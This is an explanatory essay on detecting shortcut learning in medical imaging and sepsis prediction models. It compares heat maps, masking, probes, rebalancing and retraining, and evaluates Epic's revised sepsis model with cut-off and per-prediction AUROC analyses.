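In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether people would notice when a model relied on a shortcut. They planted shortcuts in hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. For example, they added a hospital's "MGH" tag to every hand X-ray of a child who had not reached puberty, then trained a network to estimate the stage of bone growth. Their other shortcuts were a striped pattern and a blurred background.

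To confirm that a network relied on the tag, they added the tag to images that the network had not classed as pre-puberty and counted how many changed to that class. They called a network faulty if more than 85% changed and normal if fewer than 10% did.

They then measured how visually similar each network's heat maps were to an ideal map that highlighted only the tag. On this measure, 0.2 to 0.4 is weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate and above 0.75 is high. The table gives the results for hand X-rays with the tag.

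| Heat map method | Network that relies on the tag | Network that ignores the tag |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 |

The maps highlighted the tag when the network relied on it, but they also highlighted it, somewhat less strongly, when the network ignored it. A bright spot on a hospital tag therefore doesn't prove that the network uses the tag. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background, which has no obvious location to highlight.

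The researchers also compared the faulty and normal networks on images without a tag, to imitate an auditor who does not know what to look for. Three of the four methods scored between 0.35 and 0.39, which means the maps looked rather different by the researchers' own rule, yet they concluded that the maps would not expose the fault. This seems right in practice, because an auditor usually has only one network and nothing to compare it with, and a map of an image without a tag cannot highlight the tag.

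This part of the test is harsher than some real audits, because the people who reviewed maps of COVID-19 networks were looking at images that contained the suspicious markers. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) also argues, more hopefully, that some explanation methods may reveal unknown shortcuts, and it proposes a score for comparing all kinds of methods on this task.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model, whether they would recommend a network that identified dog breeds, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Those who had no warning about shortcuts gave the faulty network a median of 4 when they saw only its predictions, and 3, the middle of the scale, when they also saw an explanation of any kind.

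Among participants who were warned, only those using TCAV rejected the faulty network, with a median of 2. TCAV measures how much a prediction depends on a concept the user chooses, such as "hospital tag", so it only works if someone has already thought of the tag. The participants were not radiologists judging X-rays, and specialists might do better with images they know well.

### Heat maps as a warning at a new hospital

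After installing a network, hospitals might also show a heat map beside each prediction so that a doctor can see when the network relied on the wrong part of the image. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) tested this idea in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* They trained a convolutional network and a vision transformer (a newer design that compares patches of an image) on NIH X-rays, then tested both on images from the NIH, Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi.

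At Stanford, the hottest point of the convolutional network's Grad-CAM map fell inside the radiologists' outline of the abnormality for 57.5% of findings. When other radiologists marked the most representative point, that point fell inside the outline 88.8% of the time.

The researchers then measured how strongly each map concentrated on the chest, and tested whether this separated correct alerts from false ones. For the convolutional network, the heat-map measure had an AUROC of 0.48 at the NIH, 0.49 at Stanford and 0.62 in Hanoi. The network's own confidence had a higher AUROC at all three, from 0.61 to 0.69. Adding the heat-map measure to a confidence-based warning system set up at the NIH improved it by at most 0.011.

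Adding the measure made the warnings worse in Hanoi because the developers had learned the rule for using it at the NIH. There, alerts with more concentrated maps had been wrong slightly more often after accounting for confidence, but in Hanoi they were right more often.

Chapagai and colleagues explain that false alerts can come with plausible maps because a confident false alert comes from strong evidence for the disease, which usually lies in the chest, as it does for a correct alert. Fewer than 3% of the convolutional network's alerts had maps with a smaller share of their heat on the chest than an even spread would put there.

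The study used one summary of each map and no human readers, so it doesn't show what a radiologist might notice. It also concerns single errors, so a shortcut could still become visible when someone reviews hundreds of maps together, as with the COVID-19 models.

### Predicting the hospital from the image

In the first behavioural test, an auditor trains a second network to predict which hospital an image came from instead of the disease. If this network succeeds, as in Zech and colleagues' study, the images contain information about the hospital, but the disease network does not necessarily use it.

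In the experiment where pneumonia was equally common at each hospital, a second network could presumably still have told the hospitals apart, but this no longer helped predict pneumonia.

In a stricter version, the auditor freezes the disease network's weights and trains a small classifier to predict the hospital from the numbers the network computes just before its final score. This shows whether the network has kept information about the hospital. Zech and colleagues did something similar by plotting these numbers, and found that the hospital accounted for more of the variation between images than pneumonia did. But a network may carry information that has little effect on its output.

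In *Detecting Shortcut Learning for Fair Medical AI using Shortcut Testing*, Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2022) found that how well a network encodes age may reveal little about how much its accuracy depends on age. They trained networks to detect fluid around the lungs, then predicted each patient's age from the frozen networks. Two sets of networks encoded age about equally well, with an average error of 8.5 to 9.5 years, but accuracy changed by an average of 1.6% per decade of patient age in one set and 47% in the other. The first set was trained on data in which patients with and without fluid were of similar ages, and the second on data in which patients with fluid were much older.

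A negative result is more informative. If a good classifier cannot identify the hospital from the network's internal numbers, the network is unlikely to be using that information. But X-rays contain so many signs of where they were taken that negative results will probably be rare.

### Hiding the lungs

Masking tests remove the part of the image where the disease would appear. If a network can still predict the label, it must be using something else in the image.

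Maguolo and Nanni (2020), in *A Critic Evaluation of Methods for COVID-19 Automatic Detection from X-Ray Images*, resized each X-ray so that its shorter side was 360 pixels and covered the centre with a 300-pixel black square, which hid most of the lungs. They trained a network to tell four public collections apart. It distinguished the COVID-19 collection from the NIH images with an AUROC of 0.928, from Stanford's images with 0.987 and from a collection of children's X-rays with 0.993. Most COVID-19 studies took all their positive images from the same COVID-19 collection, so a network could have scored similarly at "detecting COVID-19" with most of the lungs hidden.

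In a second experiment, they trained the masked network to recognise COVID-19 images but left one of the three other collections out of training and used it as the source of negative test images. The AUROC was 0.68 when they left out the NIH images, 0.62 for Stanford's and 0.36, which is worse than chance, for the children's X-rays. Without the lungs, the network had learned what the training collections looked like, and it tended to class the children's images as COVID-19 because they looked unlike the negative images in training.

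Maguolo and Nanni recommend that every study using the COVID-19 collection also report a baseline that measures how well a network can recognise the source of the images. This test takes little work and needs no outside data. If a network trained on images without the lungs scores nearly as high as one trained on full images, the full-image score is no evidence that the network reads the lungs. The network may still have used them, since full images contain information about both the lungs and the source.

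*Mask of truth* (2024) sets out a more complete version for chest X-rays and photographs of the retina. It trains five networks with the same settings: one on full images, two on images with the lungs (or, in the eye images, the optic disc) removed, and two on images showing only that region. In each pair, one mask follows the organ's exact outline and the other is a rectangle around it. The rectangle matters because an exact cut-out preserves the outline of the lungs, which a large heart or a pool of fluid changes.

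Masking the lungs can only detect shortcuts outside them. A chest drain runs into the chest, so a network that relies on drains would do worse with the lungs masked, just as one that detects the disease itself would. The test would therefore miss the shortcut.

### Rebalancing the test set

An auditor who suspects that a network relies on a variable can choose test patients so that the variable no longer predicts the disease. The hip fracture study did this by matching patients on scanner, priority and other recorded details, and the network's AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.52. Such a fall shows that the network's score depended on the matched variables or on something correlated with them, but not which of these the network detects. The network may also do worse partly because matching leaves patients who are harder to tell apart.

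The simplest form of rebalancing is to calculate the AUROC separately for each hospital. In Zech and colleagues' study, this alone showed that the pooled score was inflated. The method works only for recorded variables, and the NIH collection, for example, has no label for chest drains.

### Editing the image

An auditor can also edit one detail of an image, as DeGrave and colleagues did when they swapped side markers. Pasting anything into an image can change a network's output, so the test needs a control like their random patches.

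Such an edit proves that the cue affects the score for that image. To measure how much the network depends on the cue overall, the auditor has to edit many images. To define a faulty network, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues measured the share of images whose class changed when the tag appeared. A similar figure for side markers would have shown whether DeGrave and colleagues' striking examples were typical.

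An auditor who edits images to test a model has to choose what to change, which normally means already suspecting the cue. DeGrave and colleagues partly avoided this by using networks that redraw an image from one group to resemble the other, changing whatever distinguishes the two. The redrawn images alone show only how the two collections differ. But the COVID-19 networks reliably classed a redrawn image as belonging to the other group, so the changes must have included much of what those networks relied on. A person still had to look at the changes and decide which ones were medically irrelevant.

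### Varying how much a network encodes

Brown and colleagues' method directly tests whether a network uses an attribute such as age. They train one network both to detect the disease and to predict age, with an adjustable setting that controls the second task. Raising the setting pushes the network to encode age more strongly, and lowering it below zero pushes the network to discard age. For each experiment, they trained 125 networks, five at each of 25 settings, and recorded how well each one encoded age and how unevenly it performed across ages.

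If a network uses age as a shortcut, it should perform less evenly as it encodes age more strongly, but if age is only incidental, the strength of the encoding should make no consistent difference. Brown and colleagues measured this relationship with a rank correlation. In the table, a positive value means that networks that encoded age more strongly performed less evenly.

| Task and training data | Age gap between patients with and without the condition | Correlation |
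|---|---|---|
| Fluid around the lungs, original data | 3.1 years | 0.22 |
| Same task, gap widened on purpose | 11.2 years | 0.67 |
| Same task, ages balanced | Close to none | −0.12 (not significant) |
| Acne in skin photographs | 18.6 years | 0.18 (not significant) |

The researchers knew which chest X-ray data favoured a shortcut, and the method ranked the three datasets correctly. AUROC alone would have misled a buyer, because it was highest for the data with the widened gap, at 0.901, compared with 0.882 for the original data. Brown and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.47 between how strongly networks encoded race and how unfairly they detected an enlarged heart. For that task, some networks were fairer than the original and just as accurate.

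The acne result is Brown and colleagues' main example of a network encoding information without using it as a shortcut. The network encoded age and was much less sensitive in older patients, but changing the encoding had no significant effect on that gap. They suggest other causes, such as acne looking different in older people or poorer labels. However, the correlation for acne (0.18, P = 0.07) is close to the one they treat as evidence of a shortcut in the original chest data (0.22, P = 0.02). It is safer to say that the acne experiment found no clear shortcut than that it ruled one out.

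A positive result is stronger evidence of a shortcut than a hospital probe provides, because the researchers changed the encoding and saw the network's behaviour change. It does not measure the size of the shortcut's effect. The method also requires retraining, so a hospital that buys a finished network can't run it, and it needs a record of the attribute for every patient. Brown and colleagues applied it to age and race. A developer could in principle vary how strongly the network encodes the hospital instead, and measure the AUROC at each site.

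### Newer methods for finding shortcuts

Several methods from 2025 try to reduce how much an auditor has to guess.

*RoentMod* (2025) generates modified chest X-rays to expose and correct shortcuts. It notes that heat maps require experts to review large sets by hand, whereas a modified image tests one feature directly. The user still has to decide what to modify.

*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) compares heat maps with one another. In earlier work, the same researchers compared maps for Alzheimer's disease with maps for sex and race on brain scans, and concluded that the disease networks used sex and race although nobody could see the cues. The method does not need a visible mark, but researchers must still choose which attribute to test. Overlapping maps are weaker evidence than a changed score. Ageing and Alzheimer's disease affect some of the same parts of the brain,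 so maps for the two could overlap even in a sound network.

*Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis* (2025) examines the confidence of a network's intermediate layers. Diffuse shortcuts such as noise patterns made the network overconfident in early layers, while localised ones such as geometric shapes did so in later layers. An auditor could look for unusual confidence without knowing its cause. But the paper's remedy depends on a "teacher" network trained on a small set of unbiased images, so someone must first identify which images are unbiased.

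To measure how often a method finds shortcuts, researchers need networks whose shortcuts they already know. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues therefore planted tags and stripes, and *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis* added synthetic patterns to Stanford X-rays. A method's success rate on planted patterns may not hold for a chest drain, which looks like an ordinary part of a hospital X-ray and lies where a doctor expects to see the disease.

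### Hospital identity, COVID-19 sources and chest drains

Developers could have detected the hospital shortcut in the pneumonia study without outside data. A table of pneumonia cases by hospital would have shown the gap in prevalence, and comparing the AUROC within each hospital to the pooled AUROC would have shown that the pooled score came largely from telling the hospitals apart. Both checks need only a record of each image's hospital, which anyone who pools images has. Training a probe to identify the hospital would have added little, and a heat map might have highlighted the corners of the images without proving that they affected the predictions. Developers at a single hospital would have to run the same comparison across departments and scanners, and might not think to do so.

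The COVID-19 networks would have failed almost any inspection. Before training, a table of labels by source would have shown that every positive image came from one collection. Masking the lungs would have revealed the problem even if no one suspected a specific shortcut, and reviewing heat maps did reveal it. The positive and negative images from Valencia were a harder case because both came from the same region, but counting images by hospital and year would still have exposed the difference. To find that sex or beam direction also helped the networks, inspectors would have had to suspect each one and have a record of it.

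Chest drains are the hardest of the three to detect. Comparing results by hospital would not reveal them, because drains and pneumothorax go together within each hospital. Masking the lungs would hide the drain along with the disease, and a heat map that highlighted a drain would be bright over the chest, where a radiologist would expect it. A radiologist's review of the network's errors exposed the problem. The review required no outside data or software, but it did require someone who knew that a drain means staff took the X-ray after treatment had begun.

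Testing on outside data might not have revealed that a model relied on chest drains. Zech and colleagues warned in 2018 that a network could learn to detect drains, and that shortcuts which reflect common medical practice "may even generalize well". Doctors at other hospitals also treat a collapsed lung with a drain, so a network that relies on drains could score well on their archived images and still miss a collapsed lung in a newly arrived patient who has no drain yet.

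## Does removing process features help a model work at other hospitals?

In hospital records, antibiotic orders can cause the same problem as chest drains. Doctors across the United States give antibiotics when they suspect sepsis, so a model that relies on these orders can score well at many hospitals without giving doctors new information.

Consider two invented models, each with a single yes-or-no input. One uses an antibiotic order and the other uses fever. At the development hospital, 80% of patients with sepsis and 20% of other patients have an antibiotic order on record by the time of scoring, while 60% and 20% have a fever. Doctors at a second hospital prescribe in the same way. Doctors at a third prescribe more freely, so 90% of patients with sepsis and 60% of the others have an order. Before doctors at any of the three have ordered anything, 50% of the patients who will develop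 sepsis already have a fever. The formula used earlier to rank X-rays by hospital gives these AUROCs:

| Test | Antibiotic order only | Fever only |
|---|---|---|
| Development hospital | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Second hospital, same prescribing habits | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Third hospital, freer prescribing | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| Any of the three, before doctors order antibiotics | 0.50 | 0.65 |

The antibiotic model would outperform the fever model in external validation at the second hospital, although it is useless as an early warning at all three because its predictions are uninformative until a doctor acts. The fever model would do better at the third, but only because doctors there prescribe differently, so that result would not reveal the antibiotic model's flaw.

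A developer may want accuracy at the development hospital, accuracy at other hospitals, or warnings that clinicians do not already have. In this example, removing the antibiotic order lowers accuracy at the development hospital, raises or lowers it at other hospitals depending on where the model is used, and improves the warnings everywhere. Published studies usually measure only one or two of these, so their findings about process features can seem to conflict when they measured different things.

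### The second Epic Sepsis Model

Epic's revision of its sepsis model is the closest thing to a before-and-after test in everyday care. Epic released the second version in 2022. According to Epic, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using that version in August 2025, while more than 100 organisations were still using the first.

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, published in February 2026, compares the two versions on the same patients, across 227,091 encounters at the University of Michigan, Oregon Health & Science University, Emory Healthcare in Atlanta and MetroHealth in Cleveland. Staff saw alerts only from the second version, while the first ran in the background. The researchers included Karandeep Singh, a critic of the first version, so they had no obvious reason to favor the second.

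The comparison used the Sepsis-3 criteria to define sepsis and excluded every score from after a patient met them. The second version's AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 across the four systems, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first. The second version did better at every site and alert threshold.

The researchers then repeated the cut-off test that the first version had failed at Michigan. They moved the cut-off from the time a patient met the criteria to the time of the first order for antibiotics, a lactate measurement or a culture, if that was earlier.

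| Health system | AUROC before the criteria | AUROC before the first order | Score that caught 60% of sepsis cases | Positive predictive value at that score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 0.80 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon | 0.85 | 0.82 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory | 0.90 | 0.89 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 0.90 | 35 | 20% |

The second version's largest fall was 0.03, compared with 0.15 for the first version in the earlier Michigan study, which left the first version near chance. The smaller fall is good evidence that the second version ranks patients usefully before clinicians place the orders most closely tied to sepsis. Among the patients it flagged correctly, the alert came a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours before the first order.

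The lead times may be misleading because they leave out the sepsis patients the model missed and include alerts no matter how early they came. In Oregon, a quarter of the correct alerts came more than 81 hours before the patient met the criteria. An alert three days ahead may reflect the patient's frailty and long hospital stay, and a doctor could hardly start antibiotics based on it.

"Before the first order" means before the first of three specific orders. A blood gas test, a new intravenous line or a repeated blood count can also reflect a doctor's concern, but none of these affected the cut-off. Neither did an order for intravenous fluids, which the earlier Michigan study had counted. Some of the 0.80 to 0.90 may therefore still come from other signs of clinicians' concern.

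### Did Epic drop antibiotic orders?

The published evidence does not settle whether removing process features helps. The 2026 article names the use of antibiotics as predictors among the likely reasons for the first version's poor results. It says the second version "addressed prior methodological concerns" but does not list its inputs. Tuttle and colleagues report that Epic chose 66 features from 900 candidates, but do not name the 66.

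STAT had reported that Epic was moving away from antibiotic orders, but *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* includes medications given to the patient among the inputs. Both can be true if Epic removed the order but kept a record of some drugs, or kept antibiotics in a form that adds little before treatment starts. At the cut-off for antibiotic orders, AUROC fell by at most 0.01 at each of the four systems, which suggests that these orders matter little to the scores but does not show that Epic removed them.

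Even a complete list of inputs would not show how much their removal achieved, because Epic changed several other things at the same time:

- **The algorithm.** Epic replaced a penalised logistic regression with a set of small decision trees, which can capture combinations of inputs that a weighted sum misses.
- **The label.** The first version learned to predict billed sepsis, dated to a clinician's intervention. The second learned to predict Sepsis-3, which is also the definition that the researchers used to score both versions.
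- **Local training.** Every site tuned the second version on its own past patients before switching it on. The first version used the same weights everywhere.

Any of these could have raised the AUROC even if the inputs stayed the same. The label alone may matter a good deal. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* compares three definitions of sepsis across 198,494 encounters, and the locally trained model did best on Sepsis-3.

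Live alerts may also have favoured the second version by prompting the cultures and antibiotics that count towards Sepsis-3. The researchers found no change in the sepsis rate after the switch, which makes a large effect less likely. But the rate could have stayed the same even if patients flagged by the new model received the label slightly more often and other patients slightly less often.

A cleaner experiment, which no one has published, would train the second version twice on the same patients, once with inputs that record clinicians' actions and once without them. It would then test both copies at a hospital that supplied training data and at one that did not, using scores from before and after the first order.

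The first version's AUROC varied by 0.19 across the four hospital systems, even though its weights were identical at all of them. The second version's AUROC varied by 0.10. Local training may have narrowed the range, although AUROCs tend to bunch together as they approach 1.

Differences in length of stay probably explain part of what remained. The analysis effectively used each patient's highest score, so longer stays gave patients more chances of a high one. At Emory and MetroHealth, patients without sepsis typically stayed about 5 hours, roughly as long as patients with sepsis took to meet the criteria. At Michigan and in Oregon, they stayed about 17 and 24 hours, two to three times as long as patients with sepsis there took to meet the criteria. Michigan and Oregon had the lower AUROCs. They also treat more complicated patients, which the researchers offer as a reason, and both explanations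 could be true.

### A score that depends on a blood count

The four systems needed very different thresholds to catch the same share of sepsis cases, so a hospital can't copy another hospital's alert rule. The threshold was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory. Tuttle and colleagues report that Epic suggested starting at 25, which would have caught fewer than 60% of the cases at Michigan and more than 60% at Emory, even though both had tuned the model to their own patients.

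The second version also depends on a routine step in care, the complete blood count. Epic advised the researchers to ignore scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count was available, because Epic's tests had found those scores too variable. Patients who met the sepsis criteria within that hour, without a blood count, had no usable score, so the analysis excluded them. They made up 30.1% of sepsis cases at Michigan, 20.0% at MetroHealth, 15.4% in Oregon and 9.8% at Emory.

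The share of patients excluded at a hospital depends partly on how quickly its staff draw blood and its laboratory reports results. If the excluded patients count as missed, sensitivity at the 60% threshold falls to about 42% at Michigan (0.60 × 0.699) and 54% at Emory (0.60 × 0.902). A manager deciding whether to rely on the alert needs these lower figures, although excluding the patients is defensible when testing the algorithm, since any model would struggle to warn of sepsis that is present almost on arrival.

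Unlike an antibiotic order, a blood count on arrival is often routine, and its result describes the patient's body. Removing it would probably make the model worse. However, the result has to arrive before the prediction is needed, and hospitals differ in how often it does.

### One score per patient or one per prediction

The AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92 are calculated per hospital stay. Staff see repeated scores during each stay, and a model can do well on stays without doing well on the individual scores.

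Suppose a patient who is about to develop sepsis has successive scores of 40, 30, 25 and 25, and another patient who never develops it has scores of 20, 30, 20 and 20. The first patient's maximum score is higher (40 against 30), so the AUROC per patient is 1.

If the model is instead meant to warn of sepsis within the next two time steps, only the last two scores of the first patient, 25 and 25, should be high, and the other six should be low. Each 25 is higher than the three scores of 20 but lower than 40, 30 and 30. The model therefore ranks 6 of 12 pairs correctly, for an AUROC per prediction of 0.5. The early score of 40, which counted as a success in the first calculation, is now a false alarm.

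Tuttle and colleagues ran both calculations on 31,951 hospitalisations at three hospitals near Boston, 3.3% of which involved sepsis. They used Epic's second version without local tuning, and staff did not see the scores. For the calculation per patient, they took the highest score in the eight hours before sepsis began, or during the whole stay for patients without sepsis. For the calculation per prediction, every hour they took the highest score of the past two hours and checked whether sepsis followed within eight hours.

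| Evaluation | AUROC per patient | AUROC per prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Tuttle and colleagues, no local tuning | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| Four health systems, locally tuned | 0.82 to 0.92 | 0.75 to 0.86 (sepsis within 4 hours) |
| A locally trained version that Tuttle and colleagues cite | 0.89 | 0.84 (sepsis within 8 hours) |

The share of correct alerts also fell. At a threshold of 25, it was 14.5% per patient and about 4% per prediction, or 24 false alerts for each correct one. When the researchers simulated a hospital that silences alerts for eight hours after each one, the AUROC dropped to 0.53. They suggest that false alarms early in a stay silenced later alerts that would have come closer to the sepsis.

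Tuttle and colleagues argue that the per-patient calculation is biased in the model's favour. It uses the time of onset, which nobody knows in advance, to choose which scores count for patients with sepsis, and it ignores earlier false alarms for those patients.

The untuned model has by far the lowest AUROC per prediction in the table, but the method of averaging could matter as much as local tuning. Tuttle and colleagues calculated an AUROC for each hour since admission and then averaged them, while the four-system study appears to have pooled all hours. In Tuttle and colleagues' data, 72.4% of sepsis cases began within 12 hours of admission, and scores crossed the threshold far more often in the first two hours (13.6%) than later (1.7% to 2.9%). Time since admission is itself a process feature, and a model can raise its pooled AUROC by giving high scores to new arrivals. Comparing patients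 hour by hour removes this advantage.

The four-system study applied its cut-off at the first order only to the per-patient AUROC, so it does not show how much the per-prediction AUROC depends on what doctors already suspected.

### Keeping every input

Some researchers expect models to work better at other hospitals if they rely only on causes of the outcome. They reason that causes act the same way everywhere, while other associations depend on local circumstances. For example, smoking damages arteries everywhere, but whether a fourth-floor room predicts death depends on the hospital.

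Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, tested this on 16 prediction tasks, including sepsis, death in hospital, readmission, diabetes and income. For each task, they sorted the inputs into those that almost certainly cause the outcome, those that arguably do, and the rest. They trained models on each set, then tested them on a "domain" that had supplied no training data, such as a racial group for diabetes or a region of the United States for income.

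In all 16 tasks, the models that used every input were the most accurate in the new domain, within the margin of error. They usually lost no more accuracy than the other models when moved to the new domain. In 7 of the 16 tasks, the models that used only clear causes did little more than predict the most common outcome for everyone. For death in hospital, the causal model lost less accuracy than the full model, but only because it predicted the same outcome for every patient.

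Nastl and Hardt also tested 500 random subsets of the inputs for each task. Only a few, all in one education task, did significantly better than the full set in the new domain. This is evidence against deleting inputs to improve a model's performance elsewhere.

Nastl and Hardt's study bears less directly on process features than it first seems to. Restricting a sepsis model to causes of sepsis would remove antibiotic orders, but it would also remove fever and low blood pressure, because sepsis causes them. Most of what a doctor would call evidence of a disease is an effect of it, and a feature audit would keep those signs. The study's wider category, "arguably causal", included 39 of the 40 inputs for sepsis, so for that task the comparison with the full model tested removing only one input.

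The kind of shift also matters. A new region or racial group changes which people the model is used on, but a new hospital can also change what a laboratory order or a missing value means. Nastl and Hardt themselves suggest that causal methods may be useful for predicting deaths from pneumonia among patients outside hospital, the setting of the asthma example, and for predicting death in hospital after a change in the record system.

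### When dropping an unstable input pays

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, reply that the result depends on which inputs happen to have a stable relation to the outcome across domains. They looked at three of the tasks where the full models had the largest advantage. For many of the inputs that Nastl and Hardt had classed as causes, such as place of birth in the income task, this relation changed from one domain to the next. It hardly changed for many of the other inputs, so a model with every input could rely on those.

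To show the opposite case, they generated artificial data from the formula

y = ax + s(b · r) + noise

Here x is a cause of the outcome y, r is a set of inputs that do not cause y, a and b are fixed weights, and s controls how r relates to y. The models were trained with s = 1. The model with every input performed best when s was still 1 in the test data, but the model with only x performed best when s was −1, which reversed the relation between r and y.

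The formula also shows how far a relation has to move before removing the feature reduces the error. Suppose r is a single input, independent of x, and a, b and the variances of x, r and the noise all equal 1. A model trained on both inputs predicts x + r, so its average squared error in the test data is 1 + (1 − s)². A model trained on x alone predicts x, and its error is 1 + s².

| Relation between r and the outcome at the new hospital | s | Error with both inputs | Error with x only |
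|---|---|---|---|
| Same as in development | 1 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| Half as strong | 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| None | 0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| Reversed | −1 | 5.00 | 2.00 |

Removing the feature makes the model worse until the relation has lost half its strength. Changing b makes the errors larger or smaller but doesn't move this break-even point. Real inputs are correlated and real models are not simple sums, so the halfway mark is not a rule for hospitals. But it does explain how a developer can delete a process feature that really is unstable and still get a lower score at the next hospital. Machlanski and colleagues make the general point that a small shift may not eliminate the advantage of a non-causal input.

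The formula does not account for whether a prediction comes before the doctor acts. An antibiotic order could be perfectly stable (s = 1) at every hospital and still give no warning before the doctor places it, so a developer who wants an early warning has reason to remove that input.

### Shortcut corrections in medical images

With images, engineers can train a network to rely less on a shortcut. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) examined whether such corrections still work at new hospitals. The shortcuts it studied were demographic (age, race and sex) rather than marks left by the hospital, so it offers only indirect evidence about process features.

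The researchers trained 3,456 networks on chest X-rays from one Boston hospital to detect an enlarged heart, fluid around the lungs, a pneumothorax, or no abnormality. Some networks used ordinary training, and others used corrections, such as giving more weight to groups on which the network did badly, or training it so that a second program could not recover the patient's group from the network's internal numbers. The researchers measured fairness by the gap in error rates between groups. The rate at which an ordinary network missed enlarged hearts differed by 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 80 to 100.

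At the Boston hospital, the corrections closed the gap with little or no loss in AUROC, although fairer networks sometimes gave less reliable probabilities. The researchers then tested the networks on five other public collections from the United States, Spain and Vietnam.

Networks with a high AUROC in Boston also tended to have a high one elsewhere, but fairness was much less predictable. In five of the 16 combinations of a finding and a demographic attribute studied, the networks that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere, and in three more the relation was positive but weak. The correlation between fairness in Boston and fairness elsewhere was 0.98 for fluid around the lungs and age, and −0.50 for pneumothorax and the combination of sex and race.

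A gap in error rates between men and women can open when a model moves to another hospital. A network trained on Stanford images to recognise X-rays without abnormalities wrongly cleared sick men and sick women at almost the same rate at Stanford. On the Boston images, the rate rose by 0.8 percentage points for men and 3.9 for women. Nobody could have found this gap with the Stanford data.

Yang and colleagues did find a better way to choose a network using only the Boston data. Networks whose internal numbers contained the least information about a patient's group tended to be fairer in the other collections than networks with the smallest measured gap between groups in Boston. Training a network to discard that information gave the best average result. These findings support removing shortcuts, but favour removing the information itself over tuning a network until its error rates match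 across groups in Boston.

The size of the advantage is less certain than the published P values, some below 10⁻¹⁰⁰, suggest. The tests appear to compare 1,000 random resamplings of the same 42 results, and drawing more resamples would make such a P value smaller without adding evidence. The 42 results also share one training hospital and the same five outside collections.

Age is visible in the bones and lungs, so a network that discards it may lose some real information about disease. The same could happen when removing hospital marks such as a chest drain, which covers part of the area where a pneumothorax appears. Newer, larger models still encode demographic features. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* reports that a leading model trained on images and text encoded race more strongly than radiologists could judge it, and missed disease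 more often in some groups across five public collections.

### Training on more hospitals

Developers can also keep the process features and train on data from many hospitals with different habits. In the invented example, an antibiotic order is four times as common among patients with sepsis as among others at the development hospital (80% against 20%), but only 1.5 times as common at the third hospital (90% against 60%). If a developer pools equal numbers of patients from both, the order is about twice as common (85% against 40%), so the model gives it less weight than a model trained only at the development hospital would. The pooled model then gives orders too little weight at the development hospital and too much at the third, but its errors are smaller than those of a model moved directly from one to the other.

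Pooling data from several hospitals has risks too. The pneumonia networks trained on two hospitals learned to tell the hospitals apart, because one had far more pneumonia. Pooling also cannot reveal a habit that all the hospitals share, such as giving antibiotics on suspicion of infection.

Special training methods have the same limitation. Invariant risk minimisation, for example, penalises a model for using relations that don't hold in every training domain. Nastl and Hardt applied several such methods to the eight tasks with enough domains, and none did better than ordinary models trained on the arguably causal inputs. Even a method that worked as intended would keep antibiotic orders as an input if they predicted sepsis equally well at every hospital.

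A sepsis model can perform well at other hospitals even when its inputs include clinicians' actions. Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025) tested Duke University's Sepsis Watch at Summa Health, a community health system in Ohio, in *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*. The model's inputs include antibiotics and lactate measurement. According to the preprint, *Evaluating the Portability of SepsisWatch* (2024), the test covered 205,005 encounters at four emergency departments in 2020 and 2021. The AUROC ranged from 0.906 to 0.960.

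In the preprint, the area under the precision-recall curve, which averages the positive predictive value over all levels of sensitivity, ranged from 0.177 to 0.252. Averaged this way, about one alert in four to six was correct. Three of the researchers worked for Cohere Med, a company that licenses software written by others on the team.

Sepsis Watch's good performance in Ohio is evidence against the idea that process features prevent a model from working elsewhere, but it is weak evidence that doctors learn anything new from the alerts. A model that mostly detected treatment in progress would also do well in Ohio if staff there treated suspected sepsis as Duke's staff do. Only a cut-off test could show whether the model was doing this or identifying sepsis that doctors had not yet suspected. The distinction matters less for Sepsis Watch's original purpose, which included helping staff complete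 a set of treatments, than it would for an early warning.

### Retraining at each hospital

Another approach is to retrain the model at each hospital, as with Epic's second version, so that the relations it learns don't have to hold everywhere. *Transferability and interpretability of the sepsis prediction models*, a study of intensive-care patients, observes that most new risk models do worse on outside patients and suggests that retraining on the target hospital's data may help.

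The results for Epic's second version are consistent with that suggestion but don't prove it. All four health systems retrained the model before using it, so we don't know how it would have done there without retraining. In Tuttle and colleagues' study, the model had an AUROC per patient of 0.86 without retraining, in the middle of the range for the retrained versions. The patients differed, but this result doesn't suggest that retraining is essential for ranking hospital stays by risk. Retraining may matter more for choosing a threshold or for the AUROC per prediction.

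Retraining a model on a hospital's own data makes process features more useful at that hospital. If local doctors order lactate only when they are worried, the retrained model will learn this and give the order more weight. Its AUROC on local patients will rise, but its alerts will come later relative to the doctors' own suspicions. A hospital that judges the retraining by AUROC alone would see an improvement and miss the delay.

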